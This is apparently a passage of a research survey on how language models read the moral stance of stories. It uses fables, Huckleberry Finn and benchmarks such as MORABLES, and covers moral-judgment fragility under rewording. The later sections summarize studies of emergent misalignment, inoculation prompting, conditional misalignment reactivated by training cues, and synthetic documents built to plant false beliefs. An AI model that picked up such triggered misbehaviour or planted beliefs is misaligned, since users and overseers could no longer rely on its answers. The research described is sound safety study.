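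All three questions have similar answers for Huck's decision to tear up the letter. Almost any modern annotator would say that it isn't wrong, and the novel is usually read as presenting it that way. Many of the novel's first American readers probably sided with Huck too, though some former slaveholders may not have. An annotator could still get the third answer wrong by confusing the first readers with Huck's neighbours.

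The questions are easier to tell apart in the last part of the book. Tom Sawyer knows that Jim is already free, but he says nothing and plays at rescuing him. He fills Jim's hut with rats, snakes and spiders because prisoners in books have them. Most modern annotators would call this cruel. Critics disagree about the novel's view. Some read these chapters as a satire on Tom, and others as a joke that Twain enjoyed too much. Audiences at the time liked the episode when Twain read from it on his 1884–85 lecture tour. An annotator who labels Tom's game "wrong" without explanation could be giving a personal verdict or taking a side in the critics' dispute.

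## The lesson of the whole story

An annotator could ask what *Huckleberry Finn* as a whole teaches and then work out what that lesson implies about Tom's game, instead of labelling the game directly. A story moral is a one-sentence lesson that a reader or model draws from a whole story, such as "slow and steady wins the race". To state one, a reader has to weigh together the ending, the narrator's comments and the sympathies the story arouses. The hard part is applying such a general lesson to particular acts.

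### Asking a model for the moral

Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Story Morals*, had GPT-4 answer a fixed series of questions about each text:

1. Summarize the story in a paragraph.
2. Name the protagonist, and say whether the story portrays them as a hero, a villain or a victim.
3. Name the antagonist, if there is one.
4. Give the central topic.
5. Rate the story from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).
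6. State the moral in one sentence.
7. Complete the phrase "… is good behavior".
8. Complete the phrase "… is bad behavior".

The early questions are meant to make the model process the plot before it generalizes. The last two matter most for inferring approval, because the model answers them by naming a kind of conduct.

The researchers tested the method on 144 texts, including folktales, plot summaries, personal stories from Reddit and political news. Students wrote morals for the same texts. For each text, three crowd workers then chose the most applicable of three morals, one by GPT-4 and two by students. A majority chose GPT-4's moral for 68 per cent of the texts, compared with 26 per cent expected from random choices. The figures were 60 per cent for good behaviour and 53 per cent for bad behaviour.

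However, the workers' agreement on the best moral was no better than chance (kappa 0.01). Hobson and colleagues explain that two workers could both prefer a student's moral but choose different students' morals. The votes also look almost exactly as they would if every worker had picked GPT-4's moral 62 per cent of the time, whatever the story. So the workers liked GPT-4's morals in general, but didn't agree about which stories it had handled well. They may have been responding to its style, which the researchers describe as more explicit.

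The questions allow the model to answer that a story has no antagonist, but not that it has no moral. They also require it to name something good and something bad from every story. For a tale about a trickster, a model could answer both "cleverness is good behavior" and "deception is bad behavior" about the same trick.

### Fables with a moral attached

Fables offer a way to test such answers because many already come with a moral. Guan, Liu and Huang (2022) collected 4,209 Chinese and 1,779 English stories with morals from websites to build STORAL, the corpus described in *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories*. Annotators had to separate the morals from the stories by hand. In one fable, an astrologer falls into a hole while watching the stars, and a villager tells him to pay more attention to what is in front of him. The annotators cut this advice from the story and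 recorded it as the moral.

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 709 fables, mostly from the Western tradition. A model reads a fable and picks its moral from five options. In one fable, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who removes it. A crane puts her head in his mouth and pulls the bone out. When she asks for the reward, he calls her ungrateful, since she got her head back unharmed. The right answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked".

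The researchers designed each wrong option to catch a different shortcut. The table matches these shortcuts to the options for this fable as far as their wording allows, and shows how often a large and a small model chose each kind of wrong option across all the fables.

| Option | How the researchers made it | Likely example | GPT-4o (per cent) | Llama 3.1 8B (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right moral | From the author, a translator or a later editor | "Expect no reward for serving the wicked" | 84.0 | 34.0 |
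| Similar characters | Borrowed from another fable with similar characters | "There is nothing more valuable than liberty" | 1.6 | 12.9 |
| Added traits | Borrowed from another fable, with traits of this fable's characters inserted | "… ungrateful dissension is a brave and slavish thing" | 1.3 | 13.2 |
| Traits only | Written by GPT-4o from the characters' traits, without the plot | "Gratitude can turn pain into promise" | 4.9 | 18.1 |
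| Opening only | Written by GPT-4o from the first tenth of the story | "Desperation can turn foes into allies" | 8.1 | 21.7 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 84.8 per cent. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which are designed to reason at length before answering, scored 77.0 and 66.3 per cent. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well score higher. The most common mistake for nearly every model was choosing the moral based on the story's opening. This matters for inferring what a story approves of, because stories often open with conduct that they later condemn.

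The models' training data probably included many of the fables and their morals, so the researchers altered the stories to make memory less useful. In the fable of a mountain that gives birth to a mouse, they changed the mountain to a volcano and the mouse to a rat. They also added empty sentences such as "A fact is a fact" and put a matching moral among the options. Swapping the characters lowered GPT-4o's score only from 84.0 to 82.2 per cent. Adding empty sentences at both ends lowered it to 75.7 per cent, and all the changes together lowered it to 71.7 per cent.

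Part of that drop is understandable, because fables often state their moral in the last line, and a reader who finds "It is what it is" there could reasonably take it as the lesson. But an empty sentence at the beginning lowered GPT-4o's performance as much as one at the end.

### Answers that contradict each other

Marcuzzo and colleagues also replaced the right moral with "None of the other options", making that the correct answer. GPT-4o chose it only 30 per cent of the time and Claude 17 per cent, and both usually picked a wrong moral instead.

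In a separate test, the models judged each moral true or false on its own. GPT-4o accepted 92 per cent of the right morals, but almost half of all the morals it accepted were wrong. Comparing the two tests shows that GPT-4o had called 21 per cent of its wrong picks false, and Claude 38 per cent of its own. The researchers describe the best models as refuting their own answers in roughly 20 per cent of cases, but these percentages cover only wrong picks. As a share of all fables, the contradictions come to about 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 31 per cent for Claude.

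A model that tends to choose a lesson it rates as false instead of answering "none" will probably also supply a lesson for a story without one.

Another experiment shows how easily a model can seem to know what a fable approves of. The researchers had GPT-4o write the opposite of each moral, then asked models to choose between the two. GPT-4o was right 97.6 per cent of the time with the fable and 89.8 per cent without it. Most morals are sensible advice, and many are proverbs, so a model can usually tell which of two opposites people believe. Guan and colleagues had similarly asked a model to choose between "unity is strength" and "unity is weakness". Neither test can show that a model has read the story's values instead of relying on its own.

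### From the moral back to the act

Even if the model finds the right moral for the wolf and the crane, someone still has to match the moral's words to the plot to learn which acts the fable approves of. "The wicked" must be the wolf, "serving" is pulling out the bone, and the "reward" is the payment he promised.

| Act | What the moral implies |
|---|---|
| The wolf breaks his promise | Disapproval, if the broken promise is what makes him wicked |
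| The crane removes the bone | Nothing definite; she may help if she expects nothing in return |
| The crane asks for her reward | Naive, but not wrong |

The moral of "The Wolf and the Crane" is mainly advice about what the crane should expect. Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children*, wanted stories about how to treat other people, so they left out Aesop's fables, most of which teach prudence, such as planning wisely or not being fooled. A method that read every moral as approval or disapproval would record the crane's request as a wrong, even though she asked only for what the wolf owed her.

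The result also depends on which moral the reader draws. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, point out that "The Ant and the Grasshopper", in which a hardworking ant refuses to share his food, could teach that hard work pays off or that those who have plenty should share. The first moral seems to excuse the ant's refusal, and the second condemns it.

Some morals don't recommend anything. One student in the experiment by Hobson and colleagues wrote, "There are always disagreements among family members". The radio station KUNC (2015) reported a similar message for the film *Maleficent*, that a person can be "both hero and villain". This describes the heroine well, since she curses a baby and later repents, but it contains no judgment of the curse.

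In a long story, even a clear recommendation covers only a few of the characters' acts. "Don't trust first impressions" is a reasonable moral for *Pride and Prejudice*, and it applies to Elizabeth's early judgments of Darcy and Wickham, but it doesn't help decide whether Charlotte Lucas is right to marry a man she doesn't love. A separate lesson for each episode would cover more of the plot, but the annotator would then be close to judging single acts again.

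### Who wrote the moral

A test like MORABLES treats the moral attached to a fable as the correct answer, but Aesop's fables began as an oral tradition, and later editors wrote many of the morals. "The Wolf and the Raven", for example, had no moral until Sir Roger L'Estrange added one in his English version of 1692. L'Estrange was a royalist and former government censor. In 1722 Samuel Croxall published a rival collection and accused him of twisting the fables to suit his politics.

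An attached moral is good evidence of what its edition approves of, because the editor made it part of the text. It is weaker evidence about the older tale, and weaker still about the people who first told it. L'Estrange's morals are best treated as the reactions of one well-placed reader in seventeenth-century England.

Both teams also edited or filtered the stories they collected. Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced at least one option for 152 of their 709 fables after readers found problems, and rewrote morals that reflected outdated values. Guan and colleagues told their annotators to reject examples that might violate general ethical principles, for instance through discrimination. These changes made the collections more pleasant to use but removed the stories that would best show whether a model can report a value it doesn't share.

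### Lessons that children miss

People don't always find the intended lesson either. *Does Reading Moral Stories Build Character?* (Narvaez, 2002) reports earlier findings that children generally could not extract a story's theme until age nine or ten. Adults often find it difficult too. In research from 1984, younger children who tried to state the lesson of a fable gave only lessons tied to that story.

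Narvaez and colleagues wrote four stories and tested whether people could identify their messages. The participants were 50 children with an average age of eight and a half, 54 who were nearly eleven, and 28 adults. In one story, a cashier gives a girl called Kim too much change. Participants chose its message from seven options. One of the two correct options was "Treat all people with honesty no matter what tempts you", and one of the wrong ones was "You might get caught if you keep money that isn't yours". Understanding of the themes differed with age, even after the researchers allowed for differences in reading comprehension.

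A child who chose the warning about getting caught would have missed the moral but still learned that the story is against keeping the money. Most of the other wrong options for Kim's story also imply that keeping it is wrong, but for different reasons. The study therefore measures how well children understand why an act is right, and may underestimate how often they know which act the story favours.

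An episode of *Clifford the Big Red Dog* produced a worse misunderstanding. The cartoon dogs meet a three-legged dog, treat him badly because they fear catching "three-legged dog disease", and eventually learn tolerance. The media researchers Marie-Louise Mares and Emily Acosta showed the episode to young children in a study they published in 2008. Utne Reader's *Mixed Messages in Children's Television Programming* reports that many of the children focused on the fear of disease, and one thought the lesson was to be careful "not to get germs". These children mistook the behaviour the episode criticizes for its advice. Watching the episode also did not make children view disabled children more favourably, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

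One possible reason is the structure of such programmes. A researcher quoted by UC Davis says nine minutes of a twelve-minute story may show the problem or the exclusion, leaving three minutes or less for the solution. A child who gave every minute equal weight would learn mostly from the bad behaviour. The models that chose the "opening only" option in MORABLES made a similar mistake.

Even readers who follow a story well may add their own morality to it. In another experiment that Narvaez describes, school and college students read stories about moral dilemmas and later recalled them. Those with more advanced moral reasoning remembered more of the principled arguments in the text, but they also "remembered" principled arguments that weren't there.

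### Fourteen languages and nine thousand novels

If readers draw different lessons from one story, a single moral from a model hides those differences. Wu and Piper measured how much of this variety models leave out. They machine-translated Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different language, into all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, for a total of 588. Language models then did the same task, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

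The researchers compared the morals as vectors. Morals written by GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to a typical person's moral than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals included the idea of justice.

The human morals show little sign of cultural differences, so the comparison is weak evidence that the models erase them. Morals from two people who shared a language were only slightly more alike than morals from two who didn't (a similarity of about 0.43 against 0.42, a difference that was not quite statistically significant). Most of the variety was between individuals. The comparison also sets many different people against one model playing fourteen parts, and one person playing fourteen parts might repeat himself too.

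The researchers discarded about 12 per cent of the human morals because they looked AI-generated. Removing them could have exaggerated the gap between people and models, but the main results held when the researchers put those morals back.

In a follow-up survey, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, including people from their own country. The model's morals also named values more openly. When GPT-4o was used to label the morals for ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, 36 per cent of the human morals had none, compared with only 3 per cent of the models'. With Gemini as the labeller, the figures were 5 and 0.1 per cent. People sometimes wrote morals like "Fate takes strange paths", which expresses no approval. Someone who used only the models' morals would find more approval and disapproval in the stories than these people did.

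Piper (2025), in *Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs*, used LLMs to generate story morals from plot summaries of more than 9,000 novels from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Because the morals vary in meaning, he assigned different prompts at random and looked for groups of moral keywords that tend to occur together. He calls the approach "perspectival" and emphasizes interpretation over sorting novels into fixed categories, so the output is one reading among several.

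A moral drawn from a Wikipedia plot summary depends on which events an editor thought mattered, and the summary usually leaves out the narrator's voice. A summary of *Lolita* can report what Humbert does without the charming prose in which he excuses himself, so a model reading the summary would not have to resist that charm.

### A moral for Huck

In chapter 31 of *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck's conscience tells him to return Jim to Miss Watson, but he tears up the letter he wrote to tell her where Jim is. A model asked for the book's moral might well answer "Follow your conscience", and many readers would accept that, but by this moral Huck should have sent the letter. Readers get the usual reading only by replacing Huck's meaning of "conscience" with their own.

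"Loyalty to a friend matters more than obeying an unjust law" works better. It supports Huck's decision to tear up the letter and his lie in chapter 16, when he lets two men hunting for runaway slaves believe there is smallpox on the raft. But it has no bearing on the chickens and watermelons Huck takes along the river, and it doesn't settle the argument about Tom's game. A critic who reads those chapters as satire could say that Tom betrays Jim, while one who reads them as a joke could reply that the chapters aren't about loyalty.

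## Telling the same act differently

Critics can keep arguing about Tom's game partly because Twain told the episode in only one way. An experimenter can tell the same act in several ways and see which changes alter the answer. High accuracy can't replace this kind of test, as the outcome shortcut in *Moral Stories* showed. Researchers have varied the telling both when a language model judges an act and when it learns from text that depicts one.

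### One dilemma in twelve versions

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 2,939 posts from the forum r/AmItheAsshole in eleven ways without changing the conflict. Three were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view, and six added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

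Four other models then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault in each version. This produced 129,156 verdicts on edited posts. A verdict counted as changed if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

| Per cent | Changed after surface edits | Changed after a new point of view | Changed after a persuasive remark | Three runs on the original not all the same |
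|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the last column as the level of random variation and conclude that surface edits add little to it. But three runs are more likely to disagree among themselves than one edited version is to differ from the usual answer. If a model's answers vary at random, chance alone should change roughly one-third to two-thirds as many verdicts as the last column shows. For DeepSeek V3 that is about 4.5 to 9 per cent, so chance could explain all its changes after surface edits. For GPT-4.1 it is only about 1 to 3 per cent, so surface edits seem to affect it slightly. The point-of-view effect is well above chance for every model.

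Only part of that effect comes from who tells the story. One of the two edits retold the post in the third person, calling the writer "the main person", and changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts. The other, a "first-person" version of posts already in the first person, mostly replaced the forum's own wording, so that "AITA" became "Am I at fault", and still changed 21.3 per cent. The 6-point difference between the two edits is probably a better guide to the effect of changing the narrator than the headline figure of 24.3 per cent.

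The researchers say in one place that they tailored the instructions to each format, and in another that the instructions were identical. If they did differ, some of the changed verdicts could be due to the instructions rather than the story.

Changing only how the question is asked has a large effect. The researchers tested three structured formats on 1,200 of the texts. One asked for the verdict first, another asked for the explanation first, and the third put the instructions in the system message, which sets a model's general behaviour. Verdicts from the three formats agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.55). On unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts, nearly as many as changing the point of view did.

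The researchers conclude that the format of the question matters more than anything they changed in the story. The comparison exaggerates the difference because they chose the 1,200 texts to include equal numbers of each verdict. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of the cases in which models change their verdicts.

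When the point of view changed, models blamed a single person less often and everyone or no one more often, whereas surface edits shifted verdicts about equally in all directions. Reporting that other people disapproved raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

The models were more likely to blame narrators who defended themselves. In one post, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious, and three of the four models assigned no blame to anyone. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him.

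Four models that reason at length before answering were not much steadier, changing 19.4 per cent of their verdicts on the 1,200 texts. When the researchers gave ordinary models a post with no instructions, the models mostly offered sympathy and advice, and the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. Anyone who uses a model as an annotator should therefore publish the exact prompt along with the labels.

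### Adding a feeling

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, changed the feeling that accompanies an act. They took 4,678 one-line situations from the same forum, all involving disputed norms, and had GPT-5.1 write a pleasant and an unpleasant version of each. In one situation, someone buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated every version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

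Adding the feeling also turned many fragments into full first-person sentences, so any difference between a new version and the original reflects both changes. The last column of the table mostly avoids this by comparing the pleasant version with the unpleasant one.

| Average change in rating | Pleasant feeling | Unpleasant feeling | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 |
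| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Four people (100 situations) | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

Saim and Jiang report that pleasant feelings generally raise the rating and unpleasant ones lower it. Only four of the seven models followed this pattern in both directions, but all seven rated the pleasant version higher on average. The smallest models' ratings changed the most.

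Remorse raised ratings and relief lowered them, which went against the pattern. Both effects make sense if the models treat a feeling as evidence about the person, since remorse suggests that someone knows they did wrong, and relief may suggest that they expected trouble. Fear is harder to defend as evidence. Huck is trembling when he picks up the letter, and a model that rated his decision lower because he was afraid would be doing so for a reason that has nothing to do with Jim.

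A second test used sets of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two not. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. The researchers added the same feeling to all four claims in a set, so the reasonable ones should still have scored higher. When the feeling was unpleasant, Llama-3.1-8B reversed the order in 20 per cent of the sets and GPT-5.1 in 3 per cent.

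The human comparison is weaker than the paper suggests. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' systematic shifts, but they had only four human raters, who differed greatly. One rated the pleasant versions 0.57 points higher than the unpleasant ones, and another rated them 0.77 points lower. GPT-5.1's gap of 0.36 is well within that range. The human raters also rated all three versions of each situation, so they could have noticed that the act was the same, while the models rated each version separately.

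### After a run of grim stories

A story might also affect how a model judges other cases afterwards. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, collected 300 negative narratives. A hundred were homicide stories adapted from real criminal cases, and the rest were about everyday wrongs such as deception and invasion of privacy. They gave ten models narratives from this collection and then tested the models on Moral Scenarios, a standard multiple-choice test. Each question describes two short scenes and asks in which the main character does something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards.

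After the homicide narratives, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60 to 49 per cent and Mistral-7B's from 53 to 39 per cent. The researchers reported average falls of between 12 and 31 per cent. A few models hardly changed, and some improved slightly in particular settings. Errors increased most on morally ambiguous questions and on those about vulnerable people.

Narratives told by the wrongdoer ("I committed …") lowered accuracy more than third-person versions of the same events, by up to 18 per cent in some settings. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model may take on some of a first-person narrator's values to stay consistent with the story.

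That explanation would be more convincing if all the models had become more tolerant of wrongdoing. Some GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 did, but others, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, became too strict and condemned harmless everyday behaviour. The main comparison was also between reading negative narratives and reading nothing, and a long text about gardening might lower accuracy too, by distracting the model or crowding its input. The difference between first and third person is better evidence that how a story is told matters, because both groups of models had read stories.

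The researchers grouped the narratives by subject, not by whether each one approves of the events it depicts. A murderer's boast and a murderer's remorseful confession would both count as negative first-person stories about homicide. The experiment therefore can't show whether a story that condemns a killing has less effect than one that excuses it.

### When a changed verdict is a mistake

Whether a model should change its answer depends on the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked who was at fault, Saim and Jiang asked how acceptable an act was, and Yu and colleagues used questions about whether conduct was wrong by ordinary standards, but none of them asked what the text approved of.

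The changes that Yu and colleagues found are the easiest to call mistakes, because the stories were not part of the cases the models had to judge. Reading about a murder should not change someone's answer about an unrelated lie. Surface edits, such as changing the weather, should not matter either, because they have no bearing on who was at fault.

The other edits are less clear. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" adds information about the narrator, and a judge might reasonably use it. Changing from first to third person adds no events, but it can make a one-sided account sound like a neutral report, which affects how much readers should trust it. Remorse may be a good reason to think better of the person, but not of the act.

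When the question is whether the text approves of an act, however, the telling is the main evidence. For example, Clara despises her brother for reporting the family firm's fraud to the police. If a writer rewrote her story so that the narrator and the ending sided with her, his report would be no more wrong than before. But the new story would disapprove of it, and a judge who still answered "the story approves" would have missed the change.

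A test could put both questions to a model about two versions of the same act that differ in what they approve of. The pattern of answers would be more informative than either answer alone:

| Answer to "Was the act wrong?" | Answer to "Does the story treat it as wrong?" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both versions | Changes | The model notices the framing and keeps its own verdict separate |
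| Changes | Changes | The framing has influenced the model's own verdict |
| Same for both versions | Same for both versions | The model has missed the framing, or gives its own verdict twice |
| Changes | Same for both versions | The answers are unstable |

Developers who want steady moral advice might train a model to ignore point of view and emotional wording. If the training worked too broadly, the model would fall into the third row and become worse at reading fiction.

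### Code with a warning attached

A model that can recognize disapproval in a text might still learn to do what the text disapproves of. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested this with computer code. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, on a mix of clean code and code with security flaws. In one condition, the flawed code was presented as correct, and in another it came with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then had to write code for tasks such as querying a database.

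| Training material | Outputs with flawed code (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 16.7 |
| Flawed code without a warning | 83.3 |
| Flawed code with a warning | 76.7 |
| Explanations of the flaws, without code | 33.3 |
| Indirect mentions, including fiction about hacking | 23.3 |
| Clean code only | 10.0 |

The warnings clearly failed to keep the model from learning the flawed code, though they may have helped a little. All the rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. If so, there were 23 flawed outputs with warnings and 25 without. With numbers that small, the warnings might have done nothing or cut the rate by around 25 points. The model trained on indirect mentions would have produced only two more flawed outputs than the original model, which could easily be chance.

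Much of this is explained by how a language model is trained, which is to predict each word from the words before it. When flawed code follows "DO NOT USE" in the training text, the model becomes more likely to write flawed code after that phrase, and the warning adds no penalty for writing it. A classifier used as a normative prior could add one, but it would have to recognize the flaw. Every output from the model trained on code with warnings also contained the warning, so the model had learned to reproduce the warning along with the flawed code.

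Enkhbayar also used a tool to separate the internal activity of another small model, Gemma-2-2B, into features. One feature was about equally active when the model wrote flawed code with a warning and without one. He concludes that the model represents describing a flaw and committing it in much the same way. But both outputs contain flawed code, so a feature that responds to such code should be active in both. The model might still represent the warning elsewhere.

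The experiment is very different from fiction. Flawed code does harm when somebody runs it, whatever the comment above it says, whereas a murder scene in a novel is not a murder. There would be nothing wrong with a model writing a detective novel that depicts a murder and condemns it. It would be worrying if the model adopted the murderer's conduct when giving advice or carrying out a task, but no condition in this experiment tested that.

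### Behaviour to copy or evidence to read

Warnings can work better when a model reads the text without training on it. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Harmful examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* whether this effect depends on how the prompt presents the examples.

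Researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions, many on unrelated subjects. The same advice appeared either as an assistant's earlier answers, in a pattern for the model to continue, or in documents for it to consult. The rate of harmful answers was higher when the advice appeared as earlier answers, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. It stayed below 1 per cent when the advice appeared in documents.

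Labelling the examples also changed the result. The same questions and answers had no effect when the researchers labelled them as negative examples or as other people's cases. But when they told the model to continue the documents' style and attitude, harmful answers rose from 0 to 68 per cent. Grok 4.1 showed smaller differences between these framings, and several other recent models showed none.

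Enkhbayar's result may differ partly because his model was far smaller, but the tasks were also different. A model reading a prompt can treat a villain's speech as information about the villain. In ordinary training on a novel, it has to predict the speech word by word, just as it predicts the narrator's disapproval.

### Labels that the model learns around

Several researchers have added labels to training data to mark content as false or unwanted. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments with documents written to make models believe false facts. Some began with a notice that they were synthetic and designed to instil a false belief. The notices weakened belief in the most outlandish claims but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. The result was the same when the researchers put the notices in chats instead of documents.

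This suggests that the label helped mainly when the model already had reason to doubt the claim. If stories work the same way, labeling them "fiction" might stop a model from believing in dragons, but not from believing that honest shopkeepers usually go bankrupt. That would matter for learning values, although the experiments measured belief in facts, not approval of acts.

A label can also have an unexpected side effect. For *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers taught models false facts in two ways. One dataset told the model to assert a falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other, which is closer to fiction, described a world in which the falsehood was true. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how much it still believed the truth:

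belief margin = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) ÷ standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

All the models asserted the false facts, but those with the highest margins were the most misaligned in other ways. Misalignment was lowest where the falsehood had fully replaced the truth. This is a correlation across facts that may differ in other respects, but it suggests that making a model say in its own voice what it represents as false may do more harm than convincing it that the falsehood is true. Training a model to narrate stories that everyone understands to be fiction might avoid this harm, but the experiment did not test that.

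Two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* describe a more successful use of labels. In the first, subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time", researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code with a system message that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. After training, the models rarely showed emergent misalignment when the message was removed. The second, subtitled "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment", adds a way to choose the instruction. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training were better at suppressing it afterwards.

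The position of the label may explain why this worked better than Enkhbayar's warnings. An inoculation prompt is part of the input and gives the model a reason for the bad behaviour that follows. Enkhbayar's model learned to write the warning itself, so it could supply its own cue for flawed code.

But the inoculated models had still learned the behaviour. A message saying "You are evil" brought it back, and messages that only mentioned writing code did so to some extent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same weakness in an earlier experiment, where the training examples showed users requesting insecure code for educational purposes. Models trained on those examples had seemed harmless, but GPT-4.1 trained on them became misaligned when new test prompts included cues from the training prompts.

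In these experiments, the models seem to have learned from the label when to misbehave, more than whether to. A novelist would want a writing assistant to do something similar, producing a convincing murderer inside a thriller and nowhere else. The danger is that a request outside any story may look enough like one to trigger the same behavior.

### Comments written into the training text

Other researchers have added moral judgments during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), an early example, describes using a language model to turn dialogues about harmful requests and refusals into educational articles with explicit moral lessons. These articles openly teach the opposite of the dangerous text they replace, so they resemble *Goofus and Gallant* more than a novel whose stance readers must infer.

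The behaviour that training texts depict can affect a model's own behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The study compared depictions of good and bad behaviour, so it doesn't show whether condemning the bad behaviour would have helped.

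The best evidence that comments can help comes from Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They chose about 10 per cent of their pretraining documents, including every document that a classifier rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. Another language model, guided by a written set of values called a constitution, wrote a short first-person reflection on each document. A special token marked the start of each reflection. In later training on conversations, the assistant spoke after the same token in the same reflective voice.

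The researchers compared models trained on these reflections throughout pretraining with models trained on them only in its final stage. They also trained one model without the reflections and another that did not learn from the harmful documents. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Models trained with reflections from the start followed the constitution best and made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. They did better than the model trained without the harmful documents, so harmful text with reflections was more useful than no harmful text. Models given reflections only at the end followed the constitution less well and showed no improvement on the dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the advantage of adding reflections early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the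 larger one.

Late reflections did, however, make models at least as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) as reflections from the start did.

Minder and colleagues separate the text from the comment much more clearly than Enkhbayar did. Their models learned one voice for the document and another for the person reflecting on it, and later training made the assistant speak in the second voice. That may be why the comments helped, but this is a guess because the two experiments differ in so many ways.

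In these results, labels worked even when they were introduced after training had started. Late comments were enough for jailbreak resistance, and inoculation prompts worked during fine-tuning, long after pretraining. But a label has to be present when the model learns from the text being labeled, because later repairs are less dependable. In *Conditional misalignment*, models trained on insecure code were still misaligned when a prompt contained code-related cues, even after training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. In Enkhbayar's experiment, telling the model to write secure code had no effect. Telling it that its training might be compromised eliminated the flawed code, but a developer would have to know about the problem to think of that.

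The reflections have a more basic limitation for learning values from stories. They express the constitution's view of the content, not the text's. The model that wrote them also saw only the part of a document before the point where its comment would go. If that point came just after the murder in a detective novel, the model could condemn the murder, but its input would not include the rest of the book, which condemns the murder too.
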